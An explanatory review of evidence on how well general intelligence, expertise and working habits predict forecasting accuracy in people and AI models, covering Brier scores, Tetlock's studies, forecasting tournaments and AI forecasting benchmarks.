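# How strongly general intelligence predicts forecasting accuracy in people and AI models

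## What is being asked and how forecasts are scored

General intelligence is the common factor behind a person's scores on many mental tests, and IQ tests estimate it. Forecasting accuracy is how closely the probabilities a person or computer program gives for future events match what happens. Psychologists have studied the link between them mainly through forecasting tournaments, in which hundreds or thousands of people give probabilities for events around the world and the organisers score them afterwards. More recently, researchers have tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in very similar contests.

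People often judge whose forecasts to trust by general intelligence, usually without checking how well it predicts accuracy. An adviser's intelligence shows within a conversation or two, and an AI model's general ability shows in its test results on the day of its release, but a forecasting record takes far longer to build. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) give the usual method for finding top forecasters when money is no obstacle, which is to start with thousands of people, pose 100 or more questions that resolve over the next six to nine months, and pick the best 2%. Hardly anyone who needs advice this week can do that, so they go by how clever the adviser seems. This would work well if general intelligence predicted accuracy almost perfectly, but little better than choosing at random if it hardly predicted accuracy at all. The actual strength of the relationship is somewhere in between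 and has to be measured.

### Probability forecasts and live questions

A probability forecast is a stated chance, such as 70%, that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date. A vague prediction such as "Tensions may well rise next year" can't be used to judge a forecaster because it can never turn out wrong. Much of the work goes into defining the event. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. One question asked whether China would see a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, defined as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the longest for 418, which is one reason forecasters' track records build up slowly.

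The answer must also be unknown when the forecaster commits to a prediction. Questions that meet this condition are called live questions. The condition is easy to violate when testing an AI model, because its training text may contain the answer. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, therefore built an ongoing test of AI forecasting that uses only live questions. The usual alternative is to ask about events after the model's "knowledge cut-off", the date at which its training text is supposed to end, but they had found this unreliable. Cut-off dates are estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer facts.

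Including a past question in a test can reveal its answer, even to a model that has never seen that answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a tester in 2025 who collects questions that someone could have asked in 2021 and that have since resolved. One of them is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so by 2025 the question can have resolved only if she has died, and a model can infer this from the question's inclusion in the test. The proposed remedy is to keep only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed every possible answer.

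FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, still tests on past questions. Its paper *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes replaying 1,907 resolved questions against a frozen copy of the web, which yields a full set of grades within hours. The company reports that the resulting rankings track those from live questions, but it treats live tournaments, which other people score, as the deciding test.

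### The Brier score

The standard score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was bothered by forecasters who reported whatever would score well instead of what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed a score that could not be gamed in this way. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

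Two versions are in use, and mixing them up is the easiest mistake to make in this literature. Take a forecast of 75% for an event that happens. The gap is 0.25 and its square is 0.0625. That is the score on the 0-to-1 scale, which Karger and colleagues use. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so it also counts the 25% that the forecaster gave to the event not happening, and the total is 0.125. For yes-or-no questions the original is always exactly double, and it runs from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues use this one. Their participants averaged 0.30, which looks worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets on the 0-to-1 scale by answering 50% every time. On their own scale, though, spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. (The figure is above 0.50 because some questions had three or more answers.)

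Why square the gap? Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f. On the 0-to-1 scale the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper". The unsquared gap lacks this property. Someone who believes 75% expects an average gap of 0.375 if they say 75% but only 0.25 if they say 100%, so scoring by the unsquared gap would reward exaggerated confidence.

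A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p of every event has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. So no single score counts as good for every set of questions.

ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as one minus the square root of the 0-to-1 Brier score, written as a percentage. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. The index differs from the share of questions a forecaster got right, because someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores only 51%. It ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.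 Its inventors first called it strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. With hundreds of questions, though, forecasters have almost no incentive to report a probability other than the one they believe.

Every version of the Brier score is largely insensitive to differences between very small probabilities. FutureSearch points out that forecasts of 3% and 0.3% earn nearly the same score, although they differ tenfold in odds. For a rare disaster, that difference may be the whole reason for asking the question.

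### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is assigning probabilities that match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Discrimination is assigning higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The invented record below shows three forecasters answering the same ten questions, four of which turned out "yes".

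| Question | Happened? | Measured | Base rate only | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 5 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 6 | yes | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 7 | no | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 8 | no | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 9 | no | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| **Brier score (0 to 1)** | | **0.20** | **0.24** | **0.25** |

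The measured forecaster is calibrated, since three of the five events given a 60% chance happened, as did one of the five given 20%. The second forecaster gave every event the base rate, which is the share of all such events that happen, here 40%. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because four of the ten events happened. But the second set of forecasts has no discrimination, because it doesn't distinguish the four events that happened from the six that didn't.

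The bold forecaster sorts the questions into likelier and less likely exactly as the measured forecaster does, so their discrimination is identical. But the bold forecaster is overconfident. Events given a 90% chance happened only 60% of the time, which makes the score worse than that from always forecasting the base rate, and no better than that from always forecasting 50%. A client who takes the stated numbers at face value can therefore be worse off than one who uses the base rate, even though the forecaster can tell which events are likelier.

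The arithmetic separates exactly. Repeating the base rate costs 0.24. Discrimination takes 0.04 off that for both the measured and the bold forecaster, and miscalibration adds 0.05 back for the bold one. The practical difference is that a client can often repair poor calibration from outside, by learning to read this adviser's 90% as 60%. Nobody can repair missing discrimination, because the information was never there. (Ten forecasts are far too few to establish anyone's calibration in real life; luck alone would move these figures a long way.)

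Brier made the same point with ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored worse, at 0.42. Brier added that such a forecaster would not know the 30% in advance. Someone who used a long-run rain frequency of 20% would have scored 0.44, so getting the base rate right improves the score slightly. He also warned that matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies is not enough to make forecasts useful. The probabilities must also move towards 0% or 100% on the right occasions.

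### Easy questions and hard ones

Since scores depend on the questions, comparing the raw scores of people who answered different ones can be badly misleading. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with sports and elections. A match between the best and worst teams in a league is easier to predict than a match between two equals, and an election with one unopposed candidate is easier to predict than a close race. The Brier score gives the same credit for the same probability whether the question was easy or hard. Comparisons are even less reliable when forecasters choose their own questions, because they tend to pick topics they know and questions that look easy. Among professionals, the problem may have no direct solution. If one financial analyst covers car makers and another covers telecoms, they share no questions, and a gap between their scores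 may only mean that one industry is more predictable.

The cleanest fix is to have everyone answer the same questions and compare them question by question. Where that is impossible, researchers adjust for differences between questions. Mellers and colleagues, whose participants picked their own questions, standardised the scores within each question, so that a person's result reflects how they did relative to others who tried it. Bo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates each person's skill together with each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates good forecasters from bad ones. The model's skill estimates from three years of tournament data predicted people's fourth-year Brier scores better than their raw average scores did, which is good evidence that the adjustment removes noise.

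ForecastBench uses a simpler correction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula as the raw Brier score on a question, minus an estimate of the question's difficulty, plus the average difficulty. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.20 on questions with a difficulty of 0.24, and another averages 0.10 on questions with a difficulty of 0.08. The second has the better raw score, but if the average difficulty is 0.16, the adjusted scores are 0.12 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

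The ranking then depends on the difficulty estimates, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, difficulty is the market's own Brier score. For questions generated from data series, a regression estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster at once. This works well when many forecasters have answered the same questions and less well when they have not. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark's superforecasters, people picked for top records in earlier tournaments, answered their questions in mid-2024, while the AI models now ranked against them answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but Bastani and colleagues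 concede the point about their own ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two were compared only through other models that had answered some of each set.

### How long a record has to be

Luck is the other reason for caution. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulates contests between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and rivals who make random errors. A rival whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question contests. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference in fewer than half of the contests. The simulation also assumed that the questions were unrelated. In real tournaments, one war or recession can settle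 a dozen questions together, which makes the results less reliable than the simulation suggests.

Telling AI systems apart also takes many questions. In FutureSearch's comparison, its own system beat the best single-model rival by 0.010 on a 0-to-1 scale, with a margin of error of about 0.003 either way, on 1,810 shared questions. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so on 50 questions it would have been about 0.018, which is larger than the lead. ForecastBench poses 500 questions every two weeks and still waits 50 days before listing a new model.

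Even a short record can tell a strong group of forecasters from a weak one. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average participant had tried only 15. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. This fits with the simulation, because averaging over 100 people cancels out much of the luck that can hide a difference in skill between two. But a short record is a poor way to choose between two decent advisers, so people may be tempted to go by intelligence instead.

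### General intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as pattern puzzles and memory tasks. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this in 1904, and the finding has held up since. *Pathfinder*, which introduces a short, game-like intelligence test, cites an analysis of more than 460 datasets in which the average correlation between diverse mental tests was about 0.30. A single general factor accounted for about 40% of the differences in people's scores. Psychologists call this factor general intelligence, or *g*.

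The general factor is a statistical summary, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* calls its cause a mystery. The paper also stresses that the pattern is robust. If the same people take two quite different sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly, so the choice of tests does not much change who ranks highest. A broad battery gives the best estimate, but researchers short of time use one test that tracks the general factor closely, and those who study forecasters have mostly had to use short tests of this kind. The general factor accounts for 40% of the variation in test scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skill at particular tests and error, so a person can be very bright in general and ordinary at some particular thing, which might include forecasting.

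AI models have a rough counterpart to general intelligence, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A general capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

### What a correlation means for choosing a forecaster

Studies usually report the link between intelligence and accuracy as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Lower Brier scores are better, so the correlation between test scores and Brier scores is negative when people with higher test scores forecast better, and only its size matters here.

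For someone choosing an adviser, r has a more useful translation. Draw two people at random. How often is the more intelligent one also the more accurate? If both traits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note on effect sizes, credits this use of the formula to a 1994 article by Dunlap and illustrates it with height. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at 0.40 in Karl Pearson's data from 1896, so if Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63%.

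The formula can be understood geometrically. The differences between two people in intelligence and in accuracy also correlate at r, so they can be drawn as two arrows whose angle has cosine r. The probability that the more intelligent person is the worse forecaster is that angle divided by 180 degrees. At r = 0 the angle is 90 degrees and the probability is one half. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees and the probability is one third, so the more intelligent person is the better forecaster 67% of the time.

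Two people picked at random often have similar intelligence, and then the choice between them hardly matters. The last column below gives the chance, on the same assumptions, when the two people differ by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points in the general population.

| Correlation r | Abler of a random pair is more accurate | Same, with a gap of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
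| 0.1 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 92% |

At r = 0.2, the more intelligent of two advisers is the better forecaster 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even when the gap in intelligence is obvious in casual conversation, the figure rises only to 61%. That advantage is worth having if it is free, but it doesn't justify ignoring an adviser's actual record or paying twice as much.

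Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence is ahead of about 98% of people. If the correlation between intelligence and forecasting accuracy is 0.2, the best guess for that person's forecasting accuracy is 0.4 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 66% of people.

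## Judging forecasters by expertise and credentials

Credentials such as a doctorate, a senior post or twenty years in a field are easier to check than intelligence, and clients often take them as a sign of both intelligence and foresight. The best-known test of that assumption is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), where the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored two decades of predictions by people whose work included giving political and economic advice.

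### Tetlock's experts and their rivals

Tetlock recruited 284 people, asked them for probabilities on subjects inside and outside their specialties, and had 82,361 forecasts by 2003 (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). His later articles give a total of 28,000 or 29,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question had three possible outcomes. The volunteers included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, according to Dan Gardner and Tetlock's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). One question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and others were about presidential elections, war on the Korean peninsula, the end of apartheid and the secession of Quebec. The study ran long enough to score both short-range and long-range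 forecasts.

Tetlock compared the experts with several rivals. The simplest was a "dart-throwing chimpanzee", his name for a guesser who gives every outcome the same probability. Others were simple rules, such as assuming that each country's recent trend would continue. The most elaborate were statistical models that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the scores below, on a scale where higher is better and the average expert is at zero. (Foxes and hedgehogs are two kinds of expert, explained further on.)

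| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.070 |
| Extrapolating each case's trend, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Extrapolating each case's trend, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Base rate for the whole period, future included | 0 |
| Chimpanzee | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, restrictive version | −0.025 |
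| Base rate from the recent past, expansive version | −0.045 |

The average expert barely beat random guessing and lost to both extrapolation rules. The statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. Surprisingly, base rates computed from the recent past scored worse than guessing. The base rate that tied with the experts used data from the period it was supposed to predict, so forecasters could not have known it in advance, a problem Brier had warned about.

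Specialists also gained little over other well-informed people. Tschoegl and Armstrong judge that the experts "barely if at all" outperformed informed non-experts. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's *New Yorker* review of the book, quotes Tetlock's view that contributors to top journals read emerging situations no better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers do. Tetlock also tested psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimpanzee baseline. Knowledge therefore appears to help a lot at first, but to add little beyond the level of someone who follows the news closely. For political questions of this kind, a client who pays extra for a specialist over a well-read generalist should expect very little extra accuracy.

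### Education, experience and fame

Among the experts, education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information had no statistically significant relation to accuracy. Fame was the strongest of the background factors, and better-known experts did slightly worse. Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than obscure colleagues. Tschoegl and Armstrong report Tetlock's explanation that television favours dramatic, single-minded people, who tend to be poor forecasters.

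Famous experts also have little reason to let anyone score them. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that everyone expects a big-name pundit to beat ordinary people in a tournament, so winning would do nothing for the pundit's reputation. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity to get them to take part. The advisers with the most impressive credentials therefore often have forecasting records that nobody can inspect.

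*The dismal performance* (2010) quotes a newspaper article which reports that 96% of the experts had postgraduate training and concludes that the degrees were mostly useless for forecasting. But only about 11 of the 284 experts lacked a postgraduate degree, so the study mostly compared highly educated people with each other and provided almost no evidence about how they compare with uneducated people. Statisticians call this problem range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because the people studied differ less than the whole population does. The undergraduates forecast poorly, which suggests that a wider range of people would have produced bigger differences, although students also differ from professionals in age, knowledge and interest.

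Tetlock gave no intelligence test, so his results are only indirect evidence about intelligence. People with postgraduate degrees are probably brighter than average and more alike in intelligence than the public. The forecasters' mediocre results show that a group of clever, well-informed people can forecast poorly. They don't show whether the cleverest of the 284 were more accurate than the rest, which someone choosing between two advisers would want to know.

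### Hedgehogs and foxes

Good experts differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", after a line of ancient Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had used in an essay: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs interpret events through a favourite theory and extend it to every subject. Foxes, the better forecasters, draw on many ideas and sources and are less sure of any of them. Gardner and Tetlock add that when explaining a forecast, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes "however".

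Tetlock sorted the experts by their answers to questions about how they reasoned. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the foxes as the experts with a lower "need for closure", a preference for firm answers over ambiguity. Tetlock found the distinction by searching the data for correlations with background, beliefs and thinking style. It was significant at the 1% level, but a factor found in a wide search deserves less confidence than one named in advance.

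Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. The hedgehogs' poor calibration is unsurprising, since they were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Their weaker discrimination is the more serious fault, because a client can't correct it by adjusting the probabilities they give.

Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse, perhaps because knowing more facts helps them build a stronger case for the theories they already hold. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to exaggerate their accuracy on longer-range forecasts in their own specialty. On this evidence, confident theorists are among the least reliable advisers on the distant future of their own subjects.

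Hedgehogs were also slower to learn from mistakes. Tetlock had experts state in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which the outcome should change their confidence. Take an invented expert who is 80% sure of a theory, gives an event an 80% chance if the theory is true, and gives it 20% if the rival theory is true. The event fails to happen. The expert's confidence should then be

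(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5,

a fall of 30 points. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the book, reports that surprised foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. In this example the fox would end up at about 62% and the hedgehog at 74%. In some exercises hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

Open-mindedness also made some forecasts worse. When Tetlock asked the experts to work through alternative scenarios before forecasting, the foxes took too many of them seriously and their scores fell. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios they disliked, and their scores stayed the same. Tetlock could also get more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Even the foxes, as a group, scored below the rule that continued the recent trend.

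Tschoegl and Armstrong partly defend hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters because they wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Hedgehogs can be useful in such a group, even though they are a bad choice as the only forecaster. Tschoegl's rule of thumb is to average four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. This should introduce little bias, since the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes'.

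### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan, who usually defends experts against public opinion, admired the book but thought it underrated them. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* he cited a rule in its appendix against asking the experts too many "dumb questions". Experts presumably find a question dumb when everyone in their field knows the answer, so the rule would have removed the subjects on which experts agree and left those on which they are guessing. *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* summarises his 2007 review, in which he also complained that the questions were too easy to get right by guessing at random, because Tetlock had already done the hard part of dividing the outcomes into sensible categories. Someone who guesses next year's inflation rate from all possible numbers will be wildly wrong, but choosing at random from "rise", "fall" and "stay the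 same" gives the right answer a third of the time.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of questions could matter. Suppose that on hard yes-or-no questions, experts do no better than a guesser who always answers 50%, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. On easy questions, the experts are 95% sure and are right 95% of the time, so they score about 0.05. If half of the questions were easy, the experts would average 0.15 while the guesser would still score 0.25, and the book would have had a very different reputation.

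Caplan's objection therefore substantially weakens the comparison with chance but has much less effect on the other comparisons. The extrapolation rules were more accurate than the experts on the same questions, and hard questions can't explain why foxes did better than hedgehogs.

Tetlock's later writing partly answers Caplan, who had also complained that the book did too little to stop demagogues from using it against experts in general. In their Cato Unbound essay, Gardner and Tetlock reject the "populist know-nothingism" that some readers took from the results, and stress that the foxes had real, if modest, insight. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that the study was not designed to bring out people's best work. It had no public winners or losers, and the experts had little to gain from extra effort. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge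 at Wharton), Tetlock names overconfidence as the major finding, which is close to Caplan's reading that experts overreach on controversial questions.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, argues that Tetlock tested the wrong kind of expert. Tetlock chose people mainly for their factual knowledge of a country or subject, but a China specialist's training doesn't teach how to turn facts into predictions. Someone who studies negotiation or strategic decision-making in general might forecast Chinese policy better. Bueno de Mesquita builds forecasting models from game theory, so he is partly arguing for his own approach. Still, statistical models clearly outperformed the experts in Tetlock's study, which fits his view that method matters more than factual knowledge.

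### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Unlike Tetlock's original study, the tournament compared experts with people who had proven forecasting records, and it rewarded accuracy. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, of whom 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The two groups disagreed sharply about the long run, with the median specialist putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster putting it at 1%.

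Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. On these, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports "overall performance parity". The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists answering questions in their own field scored almost the same as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. If scores within each group are normally distributed, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group only about 55% of the time.

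Two groups can be equally accurate on average and still make different mistakes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50, so the specialists were further off. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists came closer. Specialists may expect more from technology than superforecasters do, which makes their forecasts better when progress is fast and worse when it is slow. With 38 questions, a different mix of topics could easily have put either group ahead overall.

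Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The gap resembles the one between Tetlock's experts and his undergraduates. So selecting people by a relevant credential can find forecasters who are much better than a typical educated person, and in this tournament it worked about as well as selecting them by a superforecaster's record. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from knowledge, effort or intelligence.

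As in 2005, however, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The choice of questions matters here too, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such rules do well on both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, over five times the largest gap between groups. A client with access to several competent forecasters would have gained much more by combining their forecasts than by working out which kind of forecaster to trust.

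The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. So far, the more accurate forecasters have not leaned towards either the 6% or the 1% estimate, though scores from 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which would hide a modest relationship.

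## Judging forecasters by intelligence tests

Tetlock never tested his experts' intelligence. In his next large study, the Good Judgment Project, everyone took intelligence tests before forecasting, so researchers could compare each person's scores with their accuracy. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched the project in 2011 to enter a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran until 2015.

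Five university-based groups each recruited their own forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for the same questions. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) puts the total at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. IARPA chose the questions, which resembled those that intelligence agencies give their analysts. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. The organisers avoided questions with obvious answers by picking ones for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

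The Good Judgment Project won the tournament. According to Tetlock's figures, which Kokotajlo quotes, it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. Kokotajlo takes these percentages to mean reductions in the Brier score. But the project trained many of its forecasters, put some of them in teams and combined their forecasts statistically, so its victory is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence. Differences between individual forecasters within the project are much better evidence.

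### The tests

Forecasters needed a bachelor's degree and spent about two hours on a set of tests. Four of these measured intelligence. The best known was a 12-puzzle short form of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle shows a pattern of shapes, and the test-taker picks the missing one. The puzzles don't require vocabulary or general knowledge, so psychologists use them to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned facts.

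The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. The project added a four-question extension. In one item, test-takers are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and must decide whether it follows that roses are flowers. Most people want to say yes because roses are flowers, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since something other than a flower could also have petals. The last test had three questions on numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers.

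The volunteers did well on all of these tests. Mellers and colleagues report an average of 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's, against 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the Cognitive Reflection Test they averaged 2.10 out of 3, close to the MIT students' average of 2.18. The correlations below therefore come from an unusually able group, whose narrower range of scores probably makes the correlations smaller than they would be in the general population.

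### What predicted accuracy

Mellers and colleagues analysed only the 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. These people had 199 questions to choose from.

| Kind of predictor | Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Trait | Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.15 |
| Trait | Its four-question extension | −0.14 |
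| Trait | Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Trait | All four intelligence tests, combined into one factor | −0.22 |
| Trait | Political knowledge, first-year quiz | −0.18 |
| Trait | Political knowledge, second-year quiz | −0.20 |
| Trait | Open-mindedness | −0.10 |
| Trait | Need for closure | 0.03 |
| Conditions | Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Conditions | Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Behaviour | Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
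| Behaviour | Forecasts per question (updating) | −0.49 |
| Behaviour | Number of questions tried | 0.07 |

A negative correlation means that people with more of the trait or habit forecast better. The correlation for Raven's implies that, in a random pair of people, the one with the higher score is the better forecaster about 57% of the time. For frequent updating, the person who updates more often is the better forecaster about 66% of the time.

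All four intelligence tests together predicted forecasting accuracy no better than Raven's alone. At least 86% of people got each numeracy question right, so those questions were too easy to distinguish between people in this group. People who took longer over Raven's also forecast slightly better (−0.12), so that test may partly reflect patience with hard problems.

Political knowledge predicted accuracy as well as intelligence did, with a correlation of −0.22 when the researchers combined two quizzes. The quizzes asked true-or-false questions about current affairs, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute. Scores on them were almost unrelated to scores on Raven's (correlations of 0.05 and 0.08), so a client who gives an adviser both kinds of test gets separate information from each. Two unrelated predictors that each correlate at 0.22 with accuracy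 should have a combined correlation of √(0.22² + 0.22²), or 0.31.

Mellers and colleagues calculated multiple correlations, which measure how closely accuracy matches the best weighted combination of several predictors. Three traits (intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness) together gave 0.31, with open-mindedness adding almost nothing. Training and teamwork gave 0.34, two measures of behaviour (updating and deliberation time) gave 0.54, and all the predictors together gave 0.64. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in accuracy that each set accounts for, which is about 10% for traits, 29% for behaviour and 41% for everything. The researchers point out that all of these figures would be somewhat lower in new data, because they chose the weights to fit the people they were studying.

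Someone hiring a forecaster can test traits at the interview but can observe working habits only after the work begins, so the 0.64 figure is of limited use to them. Using traits alone, for which the figure is 0.31, they would pick the better of two random candidates about 60% of the time.

### Early and late forecasts

Intelligence predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. Raven's scores correlated at −0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only −0.10 on the last 50. The drop was statistically significant, and the researchers found similar results when they compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions.

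They had planned this comparison to test two views about expertise. If great expertise requires high intelligence, the correlation should hold steady, but if practice matters more, intelligent people should start ahead and the others should gradually catch up. The result supports the second view. Forecasters saw their Brier scores and rankings throughout, and some may have learned from this feedback what quicker colleagues had worked out for themselves.

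Another possible explanation is that the later questions depended less on reasoning ability. The project also moved some people into teams after the first year, which raised the share of forecasters in teams from about a third to about half. Team members shared news and arguments, which could have helped weaker reasoners keep up with stronger ones. Or people may have grown tired of the tournament, which would make their late scores noisier and weaken every correlation, including the one with intelligence. Noise would be an unlikely explanation if political knowledge had kept its predictive power while Raven's lost it, but the article makes the comparison only for Raven's.

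If practice is the right explanation, intelligence tests are most useful for judging people who have never had their forecasts scored, which probably includes most professional advisers. Mellers and colleagues note that intelligence analysts often make vague forecasts without numbers, so they get little feedback to learn from.

### How updating carries part of the effect

More intelligent forecasters did better partly because they revised their forecasts more often. Mellers and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of intelligence through updating from its effect through all other routes. In the model, a one-unit rise in intelligence went with a 0.34-unit rise in updating, and a one-unit rise in updating went with a 0.35-unit fall in the Brier score. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.12 through updating. The direct effect of intelligence was a further fall of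 0.24, so updating accounted for about a third of the total fall of 0.36.

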